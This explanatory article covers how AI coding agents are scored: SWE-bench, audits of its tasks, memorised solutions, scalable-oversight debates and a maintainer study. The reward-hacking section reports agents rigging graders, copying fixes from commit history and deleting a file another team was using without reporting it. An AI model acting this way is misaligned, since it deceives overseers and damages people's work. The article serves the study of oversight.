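# Evaluating complex software work and the role of scalable oversight

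## How software work is scored, and what scalable oversight is

Evaluating software means deciding whether a program, or a change to one, is good enough to use and to build on. Programmers run automated tests, which compare the code's results with the expected ones, and have colleagues read the code before it joins a shared project. AI systems now write many of these programs and changes. An *agent* is an AI model that works through many steps with tools, such as editing files and running programs, and researchers can already study tens of thousands of agand contributions to the code-hosting site GitHub. Companies that build agents also have to score this work to compare models and train new ones. *Scalable oversight* is the part of AI safety research that looks for ways people can judge AI work they cannot reliably check unaided.

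### One change, from issue to merge

Most software projects change their code through *pull requests*, which are proposed changes submitted for review. The project's *maintainers* decide whether to *merge* each one, or add it to the shared codebase.

Suppose a user of an online shop opens an *issue*, a written report of a bug or requested change, complaining that product pages take four seconds to load. An agent picks it up and finds that the shop recalculates every price from the database at each page view. It adds a cache, which keeps each price in memory once the shop has calculated it. The stored copy must be deleted when the price changes, so the agent finds the three places in the code that can change a price and adds a line at each to delete the copy.

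The author of a change is the first person responsible for checking that it works. According to *What to look for in a code review*, a page of Google's guide for reviewers, developers are expected to test a change properly before anyone reviews it. The project's existing tests, which a server usually runs on every pull request, check whether the change breaks anything. The cache passes both checks, since pages load quickly, the prices are right, and every existing test still passes.

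The reviewer judges whether a change fits the design and will be easy to maintain. Google asks its reviewers to look at design, functionality, complexity and tests, and to consider whether another developer could easily understand the code later. *What to look for in a code review* treats overall design as most important, and counts the developers who will have to work with the code as "users" of the change. *Critique*, a chapter by Sadowski, Kurnia and Rohlfs on Google's internal review tool, calls readability and maintainability the main goal of review.

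A reviewer who knows the shop would probably ask for changes to the cache code. Three separate lines now delete stored prices that are out of date, and anyone who adds a fourth way of changing a price has to know to add a fourth line. Suppose a colleague writes a weekend discount the following month without that line. The new tests pass because each starts with an empty cache, but on Saturday some customers pay Friday's price. If the agent had put the deletion in a single function that handles all price changes, the colleague would not have needed to know about it.

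Some of the evaluation happens before any code is written for review. According to *Code Review*, a chapter of *Software Engineering at Google*, teams debate design decisions in written proposals, meetings and sometimes prototypes, and a code review is not the time to reopen them. The reviewer therefore compares the change with decisions that may not be in the repository, and an agent that has only the repository and the issue may have no way to learn about them.

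Maintainers' decisions to merge or reject pull requests can serve as a score, but they depend on more than the quality of the code. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) lists acceptance rates of 85.8% for 20,993 pull requests from OpenAI's Codex and 55.5% for 4,673 from Devin, another coding agent, but that gap should not be read as a difference in code quality. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), based on a manual inspection of 717 agent pull requests, traced some rejections to project workflow or unwritten decisions, and found that some pull requests were merged because human reviewers had contributed feedback and commits. Among the 600 rejected pull requests in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), faults in the code accounted for only 22%, and the largest group consisted of pull requests that reviewers had abandoned. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites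 a tighter comparison between pull requests made with Claude Code and human ones from the same authors and projects. Maintainers merged the agent's pull requests less often, but the comparison does not show what they objected to.

### How a benchmark turns a pull request into a score

A benchmark needs verdicts that are easy to produce and the same every time, so it usually relies on tests without a human reviewer. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) set this pattern in *SWE-bench*. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and discarded every case in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

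For each task the model receives a snapshot of the repository as it stood before the human author's change, together with the text of the issue. It does not receive the *gold patch*, the human-written change that maintainers actually merged, nor the *hidden tests* that will decide whether its own change counts as correct. The model writes a patch, and the grading program applies it to the snapshot and runs two sets of tests. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, describe them as follows:

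- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the snapshot because of the bug or missing feature, and should pass once the issue is resolved.
- Pass-to-pass tests already pass on the snapshot and should go on passing. Programmers call these regression tests.

The task counts as resolved only if the patch applies and every test in both sets passes. The model's score is the percentage of tasks it resolves, with no partial credit for a patch that passes 49 of 50 tests.

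The average SWE-bench task has a 195-word issue, a codebase of 438,000 lines and a gold patch of 33 lines. A median of 51 additional tests per task check that existing behaviour still works. Fewer tests, called fail-to-pass tests, check that the issue itself is solved. 40% of tasks have two or more of them, and the other 60% have only one. Claude 2, the best model of 2023, resolved 1.96% of the tasks.

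Any grader, whether a test suite, a person or a model, can accept work that is not good enough (a *false pass*) or reject work that is (a *false fail*). In the shop example, a false fail could happen if the gold patch had added a function called `clear_prices` and a hidden test called it by that name. The issue never mentioned such a function, so an equally good solution that used another name would fail.

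The two errors partly cancel in an average, which can make a poor grader look better than it is. Suppose an agent submits 100 patches, of which 50 are good enough, and the grader rejects one in ten good patches and accepts one in five bad ones. The agent loses 5 points and gains 10, so it scores 55, which is close to the true 50 even though 15 verdicts are wrong. A better agent with 90 good patches loses 9 points, gains 2 and scores 83. The measured difference between the agents is therefore 28 points, when the real difference is 40. If *q* is the share of good patches, *a* the chance that a bad one passes and *b* the chance that a good one fails, the expected score is *a* + *q*(1 − *a* − *b*), so both kinds of error reduce the measured differences between agents.

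Whether a pass counts as false depends on the standard. The cache should pass if it only has to satisfy the text of the issue, but not if it has to be a change that the maintainers would merge. Stricter tests don't solve this problem. Brand and Denain point out that tests that only the gold patch can satisfy make the task harder or even impossible, so reducing false passes this way produces more false fails.

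### What the tests leave out

The issue in the shop was a complaint about speed. It left out requirements such as keeping price changes in one place and following the project's conventions, because people who work on a codebase take these for granted. Jimenez and colleagues noticed that the first models they tested neglected such requirements. In their main analysis, Claude 2's usable patches averaged 19.6 lines, while the gold patches for the same tasks averaged 44.1. They read 11 outputs closely and found that the models wrote primitive Python, made little use of the rest of the codebase and paid little regard to its style, whereas many gold patches also made structural improvements that prevented future problems. These findings show that patches can differ in such ways without changing any test result, though the sample is tiny and the models are too old to show how agents write today.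 The same researchers warned that running tests alone does not guarantee reliable code.

Benchmark builders also tend to filter out tasks where unstated requirements matter most. Brand and Denain observe that selecting merged pull requests that changed the tests favours small, isolated bugs. SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human annotators screened, has clearly written issues and well-defined solutions. This screening makes the verdicts fairer but makes the tasks less like ordinary work, where a developer may spend much of the time finding out what the person who asked for a change wants.

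Other problems appear only after grading. The tests on the cache ran before the weekend discount existed, and no test of that one change could have shown how much harder it made the next one. A benchmark could measure this only by adding further tasks that build on the agent's own code. Some problems also affect people whose work is not scored, such as the colleague who spends a Monday tracing wrong prices, or the maintainers who must read whatever agents submit.

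*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) discusses Goodhart's law, the observation from economics that a metric stops being a good metric once it becomes a target. For example, an office robot that cleans well uses a lot of bleach, but a robot rewarded for using bleach may pour it down the drain. Similarly, a coding agent rewarded for passing tests can earn the reward by fixing the fault, but also by writing code that recognises the tested input and returns the expected answer, or by suppressing an error message without fixing the error. Jason Wei, an AI researcher, makes a more hopeful argument in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). He argues that how easily developers can train AI to do a task depends on how easily they can verify the result, so AI will eventually solve every solvable task that is easy to check. If he is right, agents should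 improve fastest at whatever tests cover, and a rising score would be weaker evidence about whatever the tests don't cover.

### Scalable oversight

Amodei and colleagues also coined the term "scalable oversight" for one of their five practical research problems in AI safety. In their version, the problem is that careful evaluation takes too long to repeat for every training attempt. The cleaning robot's owner wants an office that would still please them after a few hours of close inspection, but the designers have to rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible. The paper proposed ways to train a system with few careful judgements. In one, the robot sees its true reward on only a small fraction of attempts and must work out which quick checks predict that reward, and when they stop doing so. The robot would then gain nothing by hiding a mess under the rug, because that breaks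 the link between visible dirt and the true reward. In a software project, the maintainer's careful reading corresponds to the few hours of inspection, and the test suite to the check for visible dirt.

That formulation assumes that a person could judge the work, given enough time. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) considers tasks that nobody could judge even then, such as managing the security of a large computer network, and calls them "beyond human scale". It proposes iterated amplification, which trains a model on answers that a person produces with help from several copies of that model. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) suggests that agents trained earlier could help people evaluate the next agent, and names software engineering among the tasks that have no ready-made measure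 of success.

The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) says the field of scalable oversight exists because frequent human evaluation is expensive and complex behaviour is hard to evaluate, and it lists complex code as an example of the second problem. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) mentions only the difficulty, and defines scalable oversight as supervising models whose capabilities or knowledge exceed the supervisor's. Both problems arise in software. A good maintainer can judge a 33-line patch but cannot read thousands of them a day, and a large program that agents wrote in a week may be more than any one person can understand.

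Scalable oversight is meant for training as much as for evaluation. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a reward strengthens whatever led to the model's successful attempts. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) says that when the reward comes from people's judgements, the method "assumes that humans can accurately evaluate" the work. The company expected that assumption to fail as models improved, and gave finding all the flaws in a large codebase as an example of a task too hard for people to evaluate. It also warned that models might learn to tell evaluators what they want to hear. Grading mistakes do more damage in training than in a benchmark. Passing faulty work inflates a benchmark score, but in training it rewards the fault and makes the model more likely to repeat it. OpenAI acknowledged that using AI to help with evaluation can also amplify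 even subtle biases or weaknesses in the assistant.

### The premise that judging is easier than producing

Much of this research assumes, as Leike and colleagues wrote, that for many tasks "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". Easier can mean that it takes less labour or fewer insights. If the assumption holds, a person with an AI assistant has an advantage over a similarly capable AI that produces the work, and can keep supervising as the tasks get harder. They acknowledged exceptions, such as checking a bare yes or no, which can be as hard as answering the question, although requiring an explanation restores the advantage.

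In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, made the fullest case that work is easier to evaluate than to produce. For a large class of formal problems, checking a solution is quick but finding one appears to be slow. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could not play in, and buyers can compare phones they could not build. Employers assess staff in far less time than the job takes. Leike's most concrete evidence comes from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12, yet two committees judging the same papers agreed on whether to accept or reject 77% of them.

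That figure is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5% of them. Agreement also does not prove that either committee was right. Leike also listed cases where the premise fails or may fail. Work designed to deceive is harder to judge than honest work. If reviewers suspect that code is malicious, they cannot safely run it to see what it does, so rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

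In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, alignment researcher John Wentworth disputed the premise that checking work is easier than producing it. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no algorithm can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop. Wentworth argued that everyday examples are misleading because people mostly delegate work that is easy to check, and because checkers are allowed to miss things. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only if the reviewer doesn't have to catch every error. On this view, secure software is easier to write than to verify, because the author can use simple constructions while the verifier has to rule out every possible attack.

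Paul Christiano replied in the same discussion that nobody has to accept arbitrary programs. A reviewer who cannot tell whether a program stops can send it back and ask for one where the answer is obvious. More important for oversight, he argued that an attacker can hide a flaw in a single spot while the defender has to search everywhere, but that the flaw is usually quick to confirm once an assistant has pointed to it. Wentworth answered that nobody would notice a flaw that nobody can verify, so the lack of known examples proves little, and suggested looking for examples in a contest for deliberately obscure code. Christiano had looked at entries to a similar contest, for innocent-looking programs with hidden malicious behaviour, and replied that laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly easily once someone showed them where to look. Another participant raised what seems the harder difficulty,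 that an assistant can keep reporting real problems without giving any assurance that none remain.

The dispute depends on what kind of claim is being checked. A single input that anybody can run is enough to prove that a program fails on some input, but there is no such short proof that it works on every input unless someone constructs one. Optimisation widens the gap because training that rewards work for looking good to a reviewer also rewards whatever fools the reviewer, an objection a commenter raised to *A minimal viable product for alignment*, another of Leike's essays.

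Some software is much easier to check than to write, and some is not. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* notes that a site like Instagram takes a team years to build but any layperson can soon tell whether it works, whereas following someone else's data-processing code can take as long as writing it. Good tests, prepared in advance, make a task easier to check, although somebody has to write them and they cover only what that person thought of. The cache pull request needs both an easy check and a hard one. A reviewer can time the pages to see whether they are faster. To establish that a customer can never see an old price, the reviewer would have to consider every route by which a price might change, now or after the next developer's work, and could spend a day on it without being sure. If an assistant points to one route that leaves the old price in the cache, the reviewer can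 confirm the fault in a minute.

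## The audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

Measuring how often a benchmark's tests give the wrong result requires reviewing its tasks one at a time. OpenAI organised such reviews three times between 2024 and 2026. It first screened the original SWE-bench and kept the tasks that looked sound. It later audited the tasks it had kept, and then audited SWE-Bench Pro, which it had recommended as a replacement. Each time it found many faulty tasks, and it withdrew its support from both benchmarks within five months.

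### Screening SWE-bench in 2024

OpenAI suspected that SWE-bench underrated models because some of its tasks were close to impossible. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reports that a function accepts a setting called `copy` but ignores it, and asks whether they have missed something. The hidden test passes only if the new code issues a warning, with exact wording, that the setting is unused and will be removed in version 0.24. The project's developers chose that wording in the pull request discussion, which the agent never sees.

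With the help of SWE-bench's creators, OpenAI had 93 developers review 1,699 of the benchmark's 2,294 tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and on how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed any task with at least one rating of 2 or 3. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests, and OpenAI removed 68.3% in all. It selected 500 of the remaining tasks for SWE-bench Verified.

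OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set and 16% of the original. Part of the rise came from the new set's larger share of easy tasks. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the screening had removed impossible tasks.

Both ratings were about false fails. Reviewers could only use a free-text comment field to report tests that were too easy to satisfy, so the screening gave much less protection against false passes. OpenAI also warned that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks, since the tasks all came from public repositories.

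### What the February 2026 audit found

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on February 23, examines whether the models or the tasks caused the slowdown. OpenAI picked the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem they reported.

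The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too *narrow* because they required details of one specific solution. In 18.8%, the tests were too *wide* because they checked for behaviour that was not in the task description. Another 5.1% had other faults.

The task pylint-4551 has narrow tests. Pylint is a tool for inspecting Python code, and a part of it called pyreverse draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, which declare what kind of value a variable should hold. The user wanted the diagram to show `a : String` if the code declared `a` as a string. The human author's solution added a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the issue doesn't mention, and the hidden test file imports that function by name. If a model solves the problem without creating that function, Python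 reports an import error before it can run any test in the file, and the model fails the task even if its diagrams are correct. The invented `clear_prices` function in the online shop would have caused the same kind of false fail.

The task sympy-18199 has wide tests. SymPy is a library for algebra, and its function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` finds numbers *x* such that *x*ⁿ and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. A user noticed that the function missed the answer *x* = 0 whenever *p* divides *a*. For example, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` should return 0, because 0⁵ and 17 × 17 both leave remainder 0 when divided by 17. The human pull request fixed this and two other issues, and its notes also mention support for values of *p* that are not prime. The task description covers only the missing zero, but the hidden tests cover all three issues. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the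 missing zero but failed the tests for the other two issues.

OpenAI chose tasks that had given a strong model trouble, so the 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the full 500. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%, not far above the best score at the time. The audit also provides little evidence about false passes, because the 138 tasks excluded any whose tests were so weak that o3 passed every time with an incomplete fix.

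### Contamination

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. This made the company suspect *contamination*, the presence of a benchmark's problems or solutions in a model's training data.

OpenAI's example is django-14725, a task from the web framework Django. The hidden tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django may have added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2, and considered that the hidden tests would check new behaviour. OpenAI traced this knowledge to Django's release notes. A developer working from the same snapshot of the code could not have read those notes, because they described a change that had not yet been made. So a model can gain an unfair advantage from ordinary documentation, even if its developers have removed the benchmark from the training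 data.

To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three other models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the gold patch and the tests, and had 15 turns to draw out any details the other model had memorized. It could change its prompts between turns or write the opening words of the other model's answer. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task had appeared. In the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not leaked the answer.

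All three models could reproduce details of at least some tasks, but the published examples are not equally convincing:

- Gemini 3 Flash, given only the identifier of a Django task, produced the description and the gold patch, including the new rule for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change.
- GPT-5.2, given part of a sentence from another Django task, produced the exact condition that the fix had added, though it put the condition a few lines too early.
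- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library. The gold patch had deleted those lines, so they were in the public code before the fix, and the model could have remembered them without ever seeing the solution.

The probe shows that the models had seen some of the material, but not how many points this added to their scores. OpenAI says it found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but doesn't say how large the effect was. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites research by Riddell, Ni and Cohan on older benchmarks of short programming exercises. They found gaps of 32% to 62.5% between models' performance on the exercises most similar to their training data and on those least similar. Some of the difference might arise because common exercises are also easier.

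OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. It recommended using SWE-Bench Pro until better benchmarks existed. Its probe had found fewer and milder cases of contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model had reproduced a complete gold patch from that benchmark.

### SWE-Bench Pro

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) designed *SWE-Bench Pro* to avoid both of the problems that OpenAI later described. Working at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, they collected 1,865 tasks from 41 code repositories. The gold patches average 107 lines across four files, while 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need changes to only one or two lines.

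To limit contamination, Deng and colleagues chose code that AI companies would be unlikely to train on. The 731 public tasks come from projects with *copyleft* licences, which generally require anyone who distributes modified versions to share them on the same terms. The researchers expected this to discourage companies from training commercial models on the code, though it does not stop anyone from downloading it. They kept another 858 tasks private, and took 276 from the private code of start-ups. GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks but only 15.7% of the start-ups' tasks. Deng and colleagues attributed the gap to the difficulty of commercial code, but it could also be because GPT-5 was trained on code from the public projects.

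To keep tests from failing correct solutions, SWE-bench Pro added a list of requirements to each task and, where necessary, the names of any functions that the tests would call. Supplying those names would have allowed many correct solutions to pylint-4551 to pass. Human reviewers also removed tests that were irrelevant or too broad.

The day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, described an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks that its author had carried out using Claude. Many of the tests hardly checked the requested feature. In a task from the forum software NodeBB, for example, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address. The author guessed that the benchmark's builders had accepted any code change that touched a test file, even if the change added no new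 check. Another problem was that the added requirements often described far more of the original solution than a model needed to pass the tests.

OpenAI then announced its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, on July 9, 2026, according to Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026), a Chinese news report. The audit covers the 731 public tasks. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Those 286 then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, which produced a count of 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. In the other, five experienced engineers reviewed each task, which produced a count of 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%.

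The audit sorted the faults into four kinds:

- *Overly strict tests* insist on details that the prompt does not specify. OpenAI had previously called these narrow tests.
- *Underspecified prompts* leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably infer. This is OpenAI's new name for the problem of wide tests.
- *Low-coverage tests* check too little of the requested feature, so that an incomplete fix can pass, as in the NodeBB task.
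- *Misleading prompts* point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the OpenLibrary project in which the instructions called for one space and the hidden test expected two.

OpenAI retracted its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. It explained that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, and that they may discuss much of what they want only in long conversations with each other. Such tests are often a poor standard for judging a different solution.

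### How a model can pass a broken task

In the eight months before the audit, the best pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. Some of the increase may come from differences in how people ran the models, since Deng and colleagues had already reported 43.6% in 2025. A pass rate of 80.3% is hard to reconcile with 30% of the tasks being broken, if "broken" means that good solutions fail.

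A score of 80.3% on 731 tasks means 587 passes and 144 failures. If 30% of the tasks, or about 219, are broken, then even if all 144 failures were on broken tasks, the model must have passed the other 75, which is about a tenth of all tasks. The true share is probably higher, because the model presumably failed some sound tasks too.

Low-coverage tests make a task easier, which explains some of these passes. The table repeats the calculation with each review's own count, then subtracts the tasks whose main fault was low coverage.

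| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Broken tasks that the model passed, at least | 56 | 105 |
| Tasks with low coverage as the main fault | about 30 | about 69 |
| Passes left to explain, at least | about 26 | about 36 |

Some of the remaining tasks may have had weak tests as a secondary fault, because the engineers often chose more than one label. In other cases, a model may have passed overly strict tests, which reject many good solutions, because it followed the project's conventions and happened to choose the same function name as the human author. Such a pass is legitimate, although it depends partly on luck.

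Prior exposure to the solution is the more worrying explanation. A model that has memorised the gold patch can satisfy a requirement that the prompt never states, as GPT-5.2 did with `edit_only`. According to Ganhotra, when OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it noted beside the SWE-Bench Pro score that AI companies had seen evidence of memorisation. An agent can also find the answer while it works. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026. The Decoder reports that it did so because some models had copied the correct solution from the project's commit history, the record of all changes to its code.

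Researchers cannot tell from the pass rate alone how much each explanation contributed. They would also need to know which tasks were broken and which of those each model passed. Ganhotra criticises OpenAI for publishing its findings without labels for the individual tasks, whereas in 2024 the company released all of its reviewers' annotations.

The timing of the retraction also drew criticism. In a headline, Sina accused OpenAI of a double standard for disowning the benchmark just after a competitor's model, Grok 4.5, had overtaken OpenAI's. Whatever OpenAI's motives, the LessWrong audit had reported serious faults in February, and Artificial Analysis had dropped the benchmark weeks before the announcement.

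### Using AI agents to check the tests

The July audit was itself an attempt to use AI to help people with work that is slow to check. The investigator agents, built on OpenAI's Codex, could open each project's files, run its tests and study how models had failed. This helped them distinguish prompts that lacked information from those that seemed vague only until one read the surrounding code. Several agents audited each task independently before a researcher read their summaries and decided. The engineers formed their own opinion of each task before seeing any automated analysis.

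The two reviews agreed fairly well on what was wrong. OpenAI reports that the engineers' judgements overlapped with the agents' in 74% of the fault categories the agents had flagged. But the engineers judged more tasks to be broken. The largest difference was in low-coverage tests, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

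One possible reason is that a test that is too strict fails a sensible solution, which reviewers can see, while a test that is too weak produces no such failure, so reviewers have to imagine a bad solution that would pass. The same difficulty affects the first filter. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that it let through, and the random sample in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* suggests that weak tests are common. OpenAI's estimate of 30% may therefore be too low, particularly for faults that raise scores.

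### Agents that cheat on graded tasks

An agent can also pass by exploiting the grader, which researchers call *reward hacking*. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines it as meeting a task's checks while violating its intent. The agent might alter the program that calculates its score, or look up an answer it was supposed to work out. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a task with information that would not be available in the situation the test imitates, and gives an example from SWE-bench Verified.

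Cheating is hard to count, because human inspectors and AI judges both make mistakes. Efroni plants loopholes in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a model read the full record of an agent's reasoning and actions, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the model may miss cases.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Gemini 4 Neon had a rate of 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario,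 an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between models mean little. The rates cannot be used to correct SWE-bench scores, because Gray Swan's scenarios offer different opportunities to cheat.

How much an agent cheats also depends on its instructions and on what it sees other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. When the instructions said that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. After an AI reviewer rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated, so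 a grader that catches one cheat may still have to deal with copies of it.

### Possible successors

OpenAI called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models, in place of tasks collected from old pull requests, but it did not name a replacement for SWE-Bench Pro. In February it had pointed to privately written tasks with human graders, as in its own GDPval.

Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro in its index with Datacurve's DeepSWE, one of several newer benchmarks, and its ranking changed. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and overtook Claude Code running Opus 4.8, which had 73. Codex had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, but between 64 and 84 on the other tests. A buyer comparing the two agents before and after the switch could have reached opposite conclusions, although neither agent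 had changed.

*SWE-Marathon* (2026) takes more direct precautions against cheating. Reviewers looked for ways to trick the tests, and several layers of checks block shortcuts. Agents still tried to exploit the tests or the environment in 13.8% of runs. The best agents solved fewer than 30% of the tasks, which leaves room to measure progress, but there are only 20 tasks, so each is worth five percentage points. The original SWE-bench team has moved further from single pull requests with ProgramBench, which was released in May 2026 and is listed on the SWE-bench website. It tests whether models can build software from scratch.

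It is too early to call any of these sounder than SWE-Bench Pro, which also looked like an improvement until people examined its tasks. Keeping tasks private would reduce contamination, but it would also prevent outsiders from finding faults like the ones in pylint-4551 and NodeBB. Ganhotra notes that AI companies increasingly report scores on internal benchmarks that nobody else can check, such as OpenAI's Expert-SWE. He proposes that every published score, including those on private benchmarks, come with the results of an audit, a list of any hidden requirements in the tests, a description of the checks for leaked solutions, and a second score on only the cleaner tasks.

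## Maintainers review patches that passed the tests

Auditing a benchmark's tests can show whether they are fair to the agents, but not whether the patches that pass are good enough to use. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of this second question. Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush asked maintainers, who decide what enters a project, whether they would merge AI-written patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half, even after the researchers allowed for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions.

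### How the review worked

METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email. Two work on scikit-learn, one on the documentation generator Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues, and the models pass the tests about as often on those 95 as on the full set. The patches came from earlier runs of five models by the research group Epoch AI: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

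The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The other 31 had failed, and were included to check whether the tests were rejecting good work. The maintainers also reviewed 47 gold patches, a random half of the human-written changes for the same issues. Each patch appeared as a pull request in a private copy of the project, restored to its state before the fix. The maintainer accepted it or requested changes, gave the main reason for any rejection, and estimated the patch's progress towards being mergeable, from 0 to 100%.

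METR told the maintainers that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones. Reviewers who know or suspect that a model wrote a change may judge it differently. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) found that maintainers' reasons for closing pull requests they identified as AI slop range from build failures to "looks AI to me". Maintainers in METR's study might still have remembered a gold patch or recognised a model's style. They also saw the same issue several times, in patches from different models. METR spread these patches over successive batches and found no sign that reviewers grew stricter or more lenient over time.

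The review differed from normal practice in two main ways. First, the maintainers worked without continuous integration, a service that most projects use to run tests and style checks automatically on every pull request, because it does not work on old snapshots of the code. METR told them instead that the patches had passed a set of tests. This change could help or hurt the agents, because a maintainer without the usual tools might miss a fault or reject a patch over a doubt that a quick test run would have settled. Second, because the agents had no instructions to write proper tests, METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing ones, which favours the agents.

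### Correcting for inconsistent reviewers

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the gold patches, although the projects had merged all of them. They still rated the gold patches about 90% of the way to mergeable on average, and gave around 85% of them a rating of 80% or higher. METR takes this as a sign that reviewers differ over the finishing touches.

METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its corrected score is 50%. The test scores need no correction, because every gold patch passes the tests.

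With the correction, the models' maintainer scores averaged 24.2 percentage points below their test scores (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that the models averaged about 58% on the tests and 23% with the maintainers, or 33% after the correction. On these figures, the maintainers rejected about 60% of the patches that had passed the tests, or a little over 40% after the correction.

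Dividing by 0.68 means assuming that maintainers wrongly fail 32% of good patches and never pass a bad one. If they also pass some bad patches, the true share of good ones is lower than the corrected score. But if they recognised some gold patches and judged them more leniently, 68% is too high and the corrected gap is too large. The 68% also comes from only 47 patches, so the true rate could plausibly be between 54% and 80%. METR's standard error doesn't include this uncertainty. Across that range, the corrected gap would still be large, at about 16 to 29 points.

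When METR counted a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to mergeable, the models again scored roughly half as high as they did on the tests. Disputes over finishing touches therefore don't explain the gap either.

METR also expressed the gap as a difference in *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' reviews. These numbers are less stable than the percentages, because most SWE-bench tasks are similar in length and METR had to extrapolate beyond them.

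### Why maintainers rejected patches

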